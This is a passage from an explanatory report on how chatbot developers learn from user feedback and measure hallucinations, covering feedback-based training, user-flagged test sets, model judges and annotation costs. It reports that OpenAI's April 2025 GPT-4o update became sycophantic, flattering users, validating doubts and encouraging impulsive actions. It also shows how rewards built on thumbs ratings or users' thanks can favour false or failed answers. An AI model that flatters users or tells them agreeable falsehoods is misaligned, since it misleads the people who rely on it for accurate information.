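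Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train a model. They showed that a complaint helps a model revise the answer the complaint is about, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested trained models on new questions, which came with no complaint for a judge to overlook. A judge that favors polished style could still have distorted those scores, but the reply doesn't show that this happened.

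### Training that does improve models

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on follow-up messages directly and got better results. Their method has the model look back at an answer after the user has replied. For each token in the answer, it computes

signal = log(probability after seeing the reply) − log(probability before seeing it)

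Suppose the chatbot gave "ten" a probability of 60% when it explained the doctor's note, but 5% after reading the reply "The note says seven days." The signal would be log(0.05) − log(0.60), or about −2.5, and training would make "ten" less likely in that position. Words that the reply doesn't affect, such as "amoxicillin", would get a signal near zero. Like scores for each claim, this method corrects the wrong words without penalizing the right ones.

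Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general chat) | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 |
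| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The gains on IFEval and MMLU-Pro are small, but a judge model's preferences can't explain them because neither benchmark uses a model to choose the better answer. With this method, the smaller Qwen3-4B improved at general chat, but its math and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of conversations instead of the selected ones, its math and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

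Models can therefore learn from user feedback, at least with this method, but none of these studies measured whether training reduced hallucinations. The feedback included requests for a different tone or more detail, and the test scores depended on much more than factual accuracy. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback. If a model defers to a user who insists that amoxicillin cures flu, reassessing its earlier answer in light of that feedback could make the false claim more likely.

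To settle the question for factual errors, a developer could train one copy of a model on conversations with confirmed error reports and another on the same conversations without the reports. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then check every claim in both copies' answers to new questions.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

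The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish tests that isolate the effect of the ratings.

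OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behavior felt "slightly off" |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None |

The A/B test was not an independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If the ratings rewarded agreement, a more agreeable model would score better in both training and the test. OpenAI released the update despite the experts' doubts and later said this was "the wrong call".

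The repair also shows how fixes differ in speed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because that version already existed. New versions came less often, with five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in just under a year.

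Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating.

Their account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, differs from OpenAI's on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four said that people in the A/B test had been more likely to return to the chatbot daily. If these employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than its own account suggests, and overrode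 it because the usage figures were good.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to treat behavior problems, including hallucination, as possible reasons to block a release. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might reduce flattery that people tire of, but a patient could be satisfied for years with a false belief about antibiotics.

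### Ratings of pleasure and reports of error

A thumbs up records that someone liked an answer, but people can sincerely like a false answer, so a developer can't use these ratings to measure accuracy. A comment such as "The note says seven days" identifies a claim that a reviewer can check.

OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but the user may only have disliked the answer's tone or its unwelcome news. A developer can use thumbs-down ratings to choose which answers to inspect, and treat a rating as an error report only after someone has found an error in the answer.

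An invented example shows how adding ratings to a reward can favor a false answer. A patient hopes that amoxicillin will cure flu, and the developer scores two possible answers from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Correctness | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it works against flu" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "No, it doesn't work against flu" | 1 | 0.4 |

If ratings of pleasure have weight w, the reward is

reward = (1 − w) × correctness + w × pleasure

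If the developer always catches the false claim, the false answer earns more only when w is above two thirds. If checkers catch one in five errors, roughly what first-pass annotators managed in the medical study, the false answer scores 0.8 for correctness on average and earns more whenever w is above 29%. A developer who adds thumbs ratings to a reward therefore needs to know how many errors the rest of the reward misses.

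Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results when they simply rewarded answers that users praised and discouraged those that users criticized. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from LMSYS and to 24.3 with feedback from WildChat, while Mistral improved with WildChat feedback.

Users' politeness can also mislead a model. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), very small models did simulated work by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. In an online shop, one customer thanked the model for trying and left without the shoes they had asked for. The software that scored users' reactions gave this attempt the highest score. Three of five models trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and their test scores fell from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3. Models trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded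 reached about 62.

Reading the messages more strictly helped in the shop for about two weeks, but it couldn't help when customers didn't know the outcome. In a customer service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their bookings correctly. They often clearly thanked it when it had failed, and 80% of the attempts that the models learned from were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropped from completing 23% of its test tasks to 4%.

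The users were simulated and the models were tiny, so a commercial chatbot might not collapse in the same way. But users' knowledge is limited whichever model they use, so a patient's thank-you for the flu claim isn't evidence that the claim is true.

### Matching the repair to the report

The developer of the clinic's chatbot could handle confirmed reports like this:

| Report | Quick repair | Slower repair |
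|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin doesn't treat flu | Store the correction with a medical source | Train on corrected answers about antibiotics and viruses |
| The note says seven days, not ten | Instruct the model to quote the duration from the note | Train on many invented notes with different durations |
| The clinic moved the visit by phone | Correct it in this conversation only | None, because the model couldn't have known |
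| The answer is too wordy | Change a setting for this user | Train on preferences between answers that are equally accurate |

The invented notes need different durations because a model trained only on notes where the duration is seven could learn to answer "seven" without reading them. Invented notes also keep a real patient's record out of the training data.

Even correct training examples can make a model worse at other tasks if they concentrate on one subject. In Kongsilp's customer service test, some models trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded, about three quarters of which involved airline bookings. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which it was not trained on. These figures are rough because they come from three runs and small tests. Still, a developer whose users mostly report prescription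 errors should mix those corrections with examples of other work.

A stored correction can protect users while the developer prepares a new model. Before deleting the correction, the developer should turn it off in a test and ask the new model about amoxicillin and flu in several ways. Otherwise the chatbot may appear to have learned the fact when it is still using the stored correction.

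## Testing whether reported errors come back

Suppose the developer of the clinic's chatbot has retrained the model and switched off the stored corrections. The developer can check whether the new model still gives ten days instead of seven by asking it the patient's original question. With many such reports, the developer can build a user-flagged set, a test made from conversations in which users reported factual errors.

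### From a report to a test question

Once a reviewer has confirmed the report, it takes four steps to turn it into a test:

1. Replace names and other identifying details with invented ones that play the same part.
2. Cut the conversation just before the wrong answer. If the patient's reply, "The note says seven days," stayed in, the new model could simply copy the correction.
3. Have the new model write the missing answer, with the same tools as the old one, such as web search.
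4. Check whether the answer contains any error, and separately whether it repeats the one the patient reported.

The two checks in the last step can give different results:

| New answer about the patient's note | Any error? | Repeats the reported error? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days, and the drug doesn't work against flu | No | No |
| Seven days, but the drug works against flu | Yes | No |
| Five days | Yes | No |
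| Ten days | Yes | Yes |

A developer who tracked only repeats of the reported error would count "five days" as a repair. An answer that gave no duration would pass both checks even though the duration is in the note, so the developer should also count unhelpful answers.

Removing personal details can itself create errors. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), describes a test on de-identified conversations in which GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that the de-identification caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. The same could happen with the user-flagged set, which this test did not use. If software had blanked out "12 May" in the doctor's note, a model that gave any date for the visit would appear to have invented it.

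### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI has published results on flagged conversations for several releases. The results for ChatGPT's everyday models are in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update. The results for models that reason at length before answering are in the announcement of GPT-5.4 and the system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

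| New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday models** | | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | Earlier models | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | Inaccurate claims down 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 30% |
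| **Reasoning models** | | |
| GPT-5.4 (March) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain any error |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% better, answers with an error 3% less common |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July version) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, reported errors repeated significantly less often |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, reported errors repeated significantly less often |

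The newer model made fewer errors in every comparison, but the size of the improvement depends on the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in July, and the August version made roughly 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. Both the version of Sol and the older model changed between those two comparisons. The improvement can also vary for a single pair of models, since GPT-6 Astra's gains over Sol were largest when the models had very little time to reason.

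It is tempting to multiply the results for everyday models. From GPT-5.3 Instant's predecessor to the August version of Sol, the share of errors left would be

0.775 × 0.627 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19

That would be a fall of about 81% in five months, but only if OpenAI used the same conversations, grading and kind of error rate each time. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did. It also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, so the version that Sol outperformed in August may not be the one released in May.

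Web search adds another difficulty. GPT-5.3 Instant improved more than twice as much with search as without it, so much of the gain with search probably came from how it found or used pages. A flagged error may also have disappeared because someone corrected a website. OpenAI notes that it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp, a separate test of web research, so the scores partly reflect changes to its search system and to the internet. Running both models on the same day, with the same search system, would remove most of this problem.

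The July result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it matters to check both for the reported error and for any error. An example with invented numbers would fit OpenAI's description. On 100 flagged conversations, the old model makes an error in 60 and repeats the reported error in 40 of those. The new model makes an error in 57 and repeats the reported one in 25. Repeats fall by 38%, but answers with any error fall by only 5%, because answers with only other errors rise from 20 to 32.

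### Why claims improve more than answers

GPT-5.4's two percentages look inconsistent. If its claims were a third less likely to be false, it seems odd that its answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error. But an answer needs only one false claim to count as wrong. If an answer has n claims, and each is false with probability p regardless of the others, then

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

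Take an invented model whose answers contain ten claims, each with a 15% chance of being false. Cutting that chance by a third brings it to 10%:

| | Old model | New model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim is false | 15% | 10% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one error | 1 − 0.85^10 = 80% | 1 − 0.90^10 = 65% | 19% |

The new model removes a third of the false claims, but many answers that had two or three errors still have one, so the share of answers with an error falls by less than a third. When errors are rare, the two reductions are nearly equal. If the chance of a false claim fell from 2% to 1.3%, the share of answers with an error would fall from 18% to about 13%, or by 31%.

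This doesn't prove that 80% of GPT-5.2's answers contained an error. The announcement gives only the two relative changes, and other numbers would also fit them. Claims in real answers also aren't independent, since one misunderstanding can cause errors in several sentences.

For GPT-5.5, the gap was much wider, 23% versus 3%. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer than GPT-5.4, which gives it more chances to be wrong. In the invented case, cutting each claim's 15% chance of being wrong by 23% would reduce answers with an error by 12% if the model still made ten claims, but by only 4% if it made twelve.

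OpenAI also describes GPT-5.5 oddly, saying that its individual claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, this is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because 81% × 1.23 is about 100%. OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, as in its statement about GPT-5.4.

The answer-level rate is closer to the risk of using the chatbot once, because a single false claim can harm a patient who acts on it, even if the other eleven are true. But a developer can lower that rate by making answers shorter. Publishing both rates, with the average number of claims per answer, would show whether a model had become more accurate or was only making fewer claims.

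### What changes when old failures become the test

A user-flagged set contains questions that some model has already answered wrongly, so its error rate is far higher than the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI warns about this in the GPT-6 Astra card. Choosing questions this way also distorts comparisons between models.

Suppose an old model answers 10,000 questions, of which 500 are hard for it and the rest are easy. Suppose also, for simplicity, that users report every error and each report becomes a test question. The developer then has the same model answer the test questions again.

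| Questions | Chance of an error | Errors the first time | Errors when the same model tries again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hard | 80% | 400 | 320 |
| 9,500 easy | 4% | 380 | 15 |
| **All 10,000** | **7.8%** | **780** | **335** |

When the unchanged model retries the 780 test questions it originally got wrong, it gets 335 of them (43%) wrong again. Almost half of the original failures were chance errors on easy questions, and the model rarely makes such an error on the same question twice. Yet a developer who compared the two sets of answers would conclude that 57% of the errors had been fixed.

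Rerunning the old model alongside the new one solves this problem. If a new model halved both chances of error, it would get about 168 test questions wrong. That is 79% fewer than the 780 original failures, but the correct improvement is 50%, measured against the old model's errors in the rerun. OpenAI appears to do this, since it says in its cards that figures for older models come from recent versions and may differ from those published at launch.

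Even when the old model is rerun, the new model can keep an advantage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, says that testing on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. In some cases the edge could be large. Suppose 500 questions are also hard for the new model, but only half of them are the same ones. Its ordinary error rate is still 7.8%, the same as the old model's. But on the old model's failures, it would make about 191 errors, 43% fewer than the old model's 335. If the developer built the test from the new model's failures instead, the old model would make 43% fewer errors.

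Counting repeated errors increases this advantage, because two equally unreliable models will often make different mistakes. When asked about a film director's debut, one might give the wrong film and the other the wrong year. The second would get credit for not repeating the first one's error.

How much this affects OpenAI's results depends on which models produced the flagged answers, and the company says only that they were "prior models". If many of the answers came from GPT-5.5, that model would have started at a disadvantage against GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither would have this disadvantage if the answers came from models older than both. A fairer test would use equal numbers of failures from the two models, although it would have to wait until people had used the new one.

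Developers can also write test questions from scratch. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes such tests, including some where the question contains a false premise and others where the model lacks a tool or document it needs. Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Such questions don't depend on one model's past failures or on private conversations, but they cover only the mistakes their writers thought of.

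### A test on ordinary conversations

To learn how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, a developer has to start with ordinary questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a test, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model judge with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in the answers. OpenAI's chart gives these results, with web browsing on:

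| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Here the answer-level rate improved more than the claim-level rate. The share of claims that were false was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern, probably because the answer-level rate here left out minor errors, which may have fallen more slowly than major ones. The last column shows that the newer models gained little of their accuracy by saying less. For example, gpt-5-thinking gave almost as many correct claims per answer as o3.

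OpenAI checked the judge by having people independently assess claims the judge had extracted from the answers. The people agreed with the judge 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the judge tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did. This is plausible, since first-pass annotators in Cecil and Freedman's medical study missed most of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed.

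The judge marked 12.7% of o3's claims wrong, so a person who approved every claim without reading it would have agreed with the judge 87% of the time, which makes the 75% agreement less reassuring. The sample may have contained a larger share of disputed claims, which would make 75% a better result, but the card doesn't describe the sample. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal errors that both the judge and the people missed, or errors in claims that the judge never extracted.

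A judge's mistakes can change the apparent improvement. Suppose a new model halves the share of false claims from 10% to 5%, and the judge catches 80% of false claims but also flags 3% of true ones. It would report

old model: 0.8 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 10.7%

new model: 0.8 × 5% + 0.03 × 95% ≈ 6.9%

The measured fall is 36% instead of 50%. If the new model's errors were also harder to spot, the judge would miss more of them, and the measured fall could be too large.

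The August 2026 card also uses a model judge with web access, but its section on hallucinations doesn't report another human check. It uses the flagged conversations and two other sets of prompts, one with many factual questions and one on difficult medical, legal and financial matters. OpenAI says none of the three sets shows how common errors are in everyday use.

OpenAI now uses ordinary conversations to forecast other kinds of bad behavior. For the July 2026 card, it took a uniform random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, excluding any with images or other media or from users who hadn't allowed their data to be used for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the last answer in each. OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own answers, which should have produced the same rates as before. For a group of behaviors that included fabricated facts, the typical rate was off by a factor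 of 1.5. OpenAI says its judge for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

The same check would be useful for flagged conversations. Rerunning each one on the model that made the error would show what share of the errors recur, and so how many of the original failures were due to chance.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI's descriptions of the user-flagged set leave out several facts that outsiders need to judge the results, including the number of conversations. If 80% of GPT-5.4's answers on the set contained an error, a 3% relative fall would bring this to 77.6%, a difference of 2.4 points. With 1,000 conversations, chance could easily shift the difference by 3.6 points in either direction, so GPT-5.5's improvement might not be real. With 10,000, that margin would be about 1.1 points. Either margin would be narrower if the models tended to fail on the same questions.

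OpenAI also doesn't explain how it confirmed that the flagged answers were wrong. This matters less for the first check, because the judge looks for errors from scratch, but mistaken reports could badly distort the second. If a patient had wrongly reported the statement that amoxicillin doesn't work against flu, a new model that gave the same answer would appear to repeat an error.

The most important unknown is whether OpenAI trained its models on similar cases. The company may train on conversations that users rate, so flagged ones could end up in the training data unless someone excludes them. A model trained on the patient's conversation with the right answer could write "seven days" without having improved at reading notes.

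The developer should put all reports of the same claim in either the training set or the test set, because keeping the exact test conversations out of training isn't enough. If 300 patients report the flu claim and the developer trains on 200 of their conversations, the other 100 test only whether the model learned that one fact, not whether it avoids errors in general. For errors like the one about the ten days, the developer should test on notes with different drugs and durations from those in the training examples.

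Outsiders have had trouble even with a simpler figure. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark appears to measure a model's false statements about its own capabilities, so it isn't the user-flagged set. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that the rates changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then back again. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's with the first pair of numbers and 79% lower with the second.

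OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said the system card gave "barely any details" about the benchmark and did not even include the number of test items.

Publishing the flagged conversations would answer some of these questions, but it would expose private material and let other developers train on it. OpenAI could instead publish the number of conversations, the models that produced the original errors and the result of rerunning those models. It could also let an outside evaluator choose and record a random sample of the conversations before training begins, then later check that none of them entered the training data.

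## What each method costs and how to divide the work

Someone has to find an error before a developer can test whether it comes back. Experts charge for every answer they read, including the correct ones. Users report errors for free, but they report few, and only after the chatbot has already given someone a wrong answer.

| Cost | Expert annotation | User reports |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Pay for every answer read | None |
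| Preparation | Guidelines, qualification tests, training, a pilot | A form, and software to screen what arrives |
| Second opinions | More labels, then adjudication | An expert to verify each report that passes screening |
| Privacy | Low if the questions are invented | Masking personal details, recording consent, restricting access |
| Delay | Weeks or months before release | However long it takes a user to notice |
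| Harm | Errors that the experts miss | Errors that people believe before anyone reports them |

### Pay and time

Pay depends on the profession and the country. Cecil and Freedman paid general practitioners $130 an hour to adjudicate medical answers, over four times the $30 rate for fact-checkers. Their hourly first-pass staff earned more than $18. Lawyers earned much less than the general practitioners in two Asian studies. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise laypeople on Chinese law, paid people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of legal questions in Korean, paid experts about $30.

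Time varies even more. People labelled roughly 350 short claims an hour for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of hallucination detectors. Crowd workers spent about two minutes on each short text for *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had PhD students check claims from AI-written research reports in the students' own fields. The project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each. At the average pay of $30 an hour, that comes to nearly $13 a claim.

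| Study | Item | Annotators | Pay per hour | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MUCH* | Short claim | Not described | Not given | 10 seconds |
| *LexPilot* | Legal question | Law graduates | $15 | 1 minute |
| *KoBLEX* | Legal question and answer | Legal experts | $30 | 2 minutes |
| Kasner and colleagues | Text of about 120 words | Crowd workers | £9 or slightly more | 2 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | Claim in a research report | Mostly PhD students | $30 | 25 minutes |

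The legal experts weren't looking for hallucinations, so their times are only a rough guide to how long checking takes. The other three rows suggest that checking time depends mostly on the source. Comparing a dose with a doctor's note takes seconds, while checking a claim about a whole field of research may require an expert to read several papers.

Wages are only part of the cost. Kasner and colleagues tested 230 crowd workers and kept 50, so a developer who pays candidates to take such a test pays for more than four tests per annotator hired. Experts also take a long time to find and can't work on hard claims all day. Two experts needed 21 days and 170 to 250 hours of work to label legal agents' errors for *LexAgentHallu* (2026). In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in one branch of language model research took longer and made more mistakes when checking a report on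 a neighboring branch.

### The cost of one confirmed error

Hourly pay doesn't show which method is cheapest, because the methods find different numbers of errors. A better measure is

cost per error found = cost of checking one answer ÷ (errors per answer × share of errors found)

Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each answer, so each answer costs $20. The answers contain 0.5 errors on average, and the expert finds a fifth of them, about the share that first-pass annotators found in the medical study. The cost is

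$20 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = $200

At a general practitioner's $130 an hour, it would be $433.

A second expert who reads the same answers independently would raise the share of errors found to 36% if the two experts' misses were unrelated. Each answer would then cost $40 to check and yield an average of 0.18 errors, or $222 per error. If the experts tended to miss the same errors, the second would find fewer new ones and the cost per error would be higher. Resolving their disagreements would also add to the cost.

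Now suppose a model judge reads every answer first and the expert checks only what it flags. Confirming is usually faster than searching. For *MRMR* (2025), a test of search systems, annotators took ten minutes to label a question and validators took four to check the label. In this invented case, the judge costs $1 an answer, finds 70% of the errors and raises one false alarm for every ten answers. The expert takes six minutes over each flag, which costs $6. An average answer produces 0.35 true flags and 0.1 false ones, so each confirmed error costs

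($1 + 0.45 × $6) ÷ 0.35 ≈ $11

User reports need different assumptions. Out of a million answers with 500,000 errors, suppose users correctly report one error in 500 and also send 100 mistaken reports. Screening costs $0.50 a report, and it keeps 90% of the true reports and 10% of the mistaken ones. An expert then spends ten minutes, or $10, on each report that is left. The form, the privacy work and the security cost $9,000 however many reports arrive. That gives

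($9,000 + 1,100 × $0.50 + 910 × $10) ÷ 900 ≈ $21

If the model improves and nothing else changes, every method becomes more expensive:

| Method | 50 errors per 100 answers | 10 errors per 100 answers | 2 errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $200 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert confirms a judge's flags | $11 | $29 | $120 |
| Screened user reports | $21 | $61 | $265 |

The expert working alone has to read 25 times as many answers to find the same number of errors. With the judge, the cost rises about 11-fold, mainly because the judge also has to read 25 times as many answers for each error. False alarms add to the cost, and at two errors per 100 answers, 88% of the flags are false. The cost of user reports rises because the fixed $9,000 is spread over fewer reports.

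A better model may also make subtler errors. If the expert caught a tenth of them instead of a fifth, the cost of finding one would rise from $5,000 to $10,000. That is worth paying to find a wrong dose that a chatbot would repeat to thousands of patients, but not to find a wrong release date for a film.

The figure for user reports also leaves out harm to users, who encounter about 556 errors for each one that the developer confirms this way. If each error did ten cents' worth of damage on average, the total would be about $56, more than twice the $21 that the developer pays at the highest error rate. A developer who waits for reports instead of checking answers before release accepts this damage, even though the reporting form doesn't cause it.

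### When an expert reviews a model's suggestions

The $11 figure is based on an expert who accepts every true flag and rejects every false one. To measure how experts actually respond, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers, 120 of them containing planted errors, among the others. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the 143 correctly. After reviewing the verdicts and evidence of three model checkers, one after another, they labelled 90.9% correctly.

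In the first of these reviews, each hidden claim fell into one of four groups:

| Expert's first label | Model's verdict | Share of claims | What the expert did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 28% | Corrected the label four times out of five |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | Kept the right label about five times out of six |
| Right | Right | 45% | Always kept the right label |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | Never found the right label |

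The three reviews together also took less time than the first labelling, which accounted for 65.5% of the experts' time on the test claims. However, no group of experts rechecked the claims without a model's help, so part of the improvement may have come from rechecking alone.

If the expert in the invented example accepts 80% of true flags, in line with these rates, the cost per confirmed error rises from $11 to $13. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the expert wrongly accepts 17% of them, about 6% of "confirmed" errors would not be errors when there are 50 errors per 100 answers, and about 61% would not be when there are two. The 61% figure is a rough warning, because most of the hidden claims were false, so a wrong verdict on them usually meant that the model had approved an error, not that it had raised a false alarm. Still, a developer with an accurate chatbot should have a second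 person check the flags that the first one accepts.

### How far models can replace annotators

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with people at highlighting errors in text. In the main task, other models had written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports from tables of data, so the annotators could check the texts against the data.

| | Crowd workers | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
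|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 texts | $500 | $3.60 | $10.50 |
| Time per text | 129 seconds | 22 seconds | 9 seconds |

All six models' highlights overlapped with the crowd workers' highlights more than the workers' highlights overlapped with each other. The models did less well on two other tasks, where they were compared with professional translators and with propaganda experts.

The researchers also inspected a sample of the highlights and judged 49.5% of the models' and 45.3% of the crowd workers' fully correct. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only the models' sample included the propaganda task, and because the researchers drew the same number of the models' highlights from each error category, so rare kinds of error counted as much as common ones. They checked only highlighted text, so the figures don't show how many errors either group missed. The safest conclusion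 is that crowd workers' labels were a poor standard for this task, and that a developer could get labels of similar quality for less than a hundredth of the price. Kasner and colleagues advise checking any new setup against an expert-labelled sample. Both models tested without the detailed guidelines did worse.

Other projects report similar savings. For *MUCH*, model labels cost roughly $50, while human labeling would have taken about 100 hours. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports a cost of $535 for GPT-4o's labels and estimates that human labels for part of an older dataset, RAGTruth, cost about $3,000. The datasets differ, and the $3,000 figure is a guess by people outside the RAGTruth project.

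Cheap labels are poor value if they measure the wrong thing. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven model judges' labels with one person's labels on the study's 900 answers. In the table, the "unsupported" prompt described the faithfulness rule, and the "false" prompt described the factual rule, which the person had followed. The figures show the range of kappa across answers from three small models.

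| Judge | "Unsupported" prompt | "False" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

A second person who labelled 300 of the answers reached 0.81. With the right prompt, the best judges came close to that on two of the three models' answers, but none exceeded 0.71 on the third's. With the wrong prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, while the person had flagged 153. A developer using those labels would have reported a hallucination rate of 99% instead of 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same instructions more loosely, so a stronger model won't necessarily apply them as intended. Lengthening the second prompt didn't consistently improve the results.

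A judge can also estimate the hallucination rate accurately while mislabeling many individual answers. On Llama-3-8B's answers, Claude Opus 4.7 with the "false" prompt raised 17 false alarms and missed 18 hallucinations. These mistakes nearly cancelled out, so its rate was within half a point of the human annotator's. That is accurate enough for tracking progress, but a training set built from those labels would have 35 mistakes in 300 examples. Some of the 35 may be the annotator's mistakes, since the study used one person's labels as its standard.

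The case for replacing human annotators goes back to SAFE, a checker that splits an answer into facts, searches Google for each one and has a model judge the results. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues put its cost at $0.19 an answer, compared with $4 for crowd workers. SAFE agreed with the crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. They didn't examine the facts on which both agreed, so they would have missed any mistakes that SAFE and the crowd workers shared.

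Those facts came from short biographies. On claims from research reports, Huang and colleagues found that SAFE was right only 55.9% of the time, even with the newer GPT-4.1. By their counts, about 59% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved everything would have done slightly better. Short search results seldom contain enough evidence to settle such claims, and SAFE tended to reject claims it couldn't find support for. Their own checker reads whole documents and was right 83.4% of the time, at $1.16 a claim. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 a claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%. This checker had also proposed some of the corrections to the test's labels, which may have inflated its score.

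At $1.16 a claim, checking the six claims about amoxicillin would cost about $7, and checking a research report with 300 claims would cost $348. Having the PhD students check the same report would cost about $3,800.

### Where to spend scarce expert time

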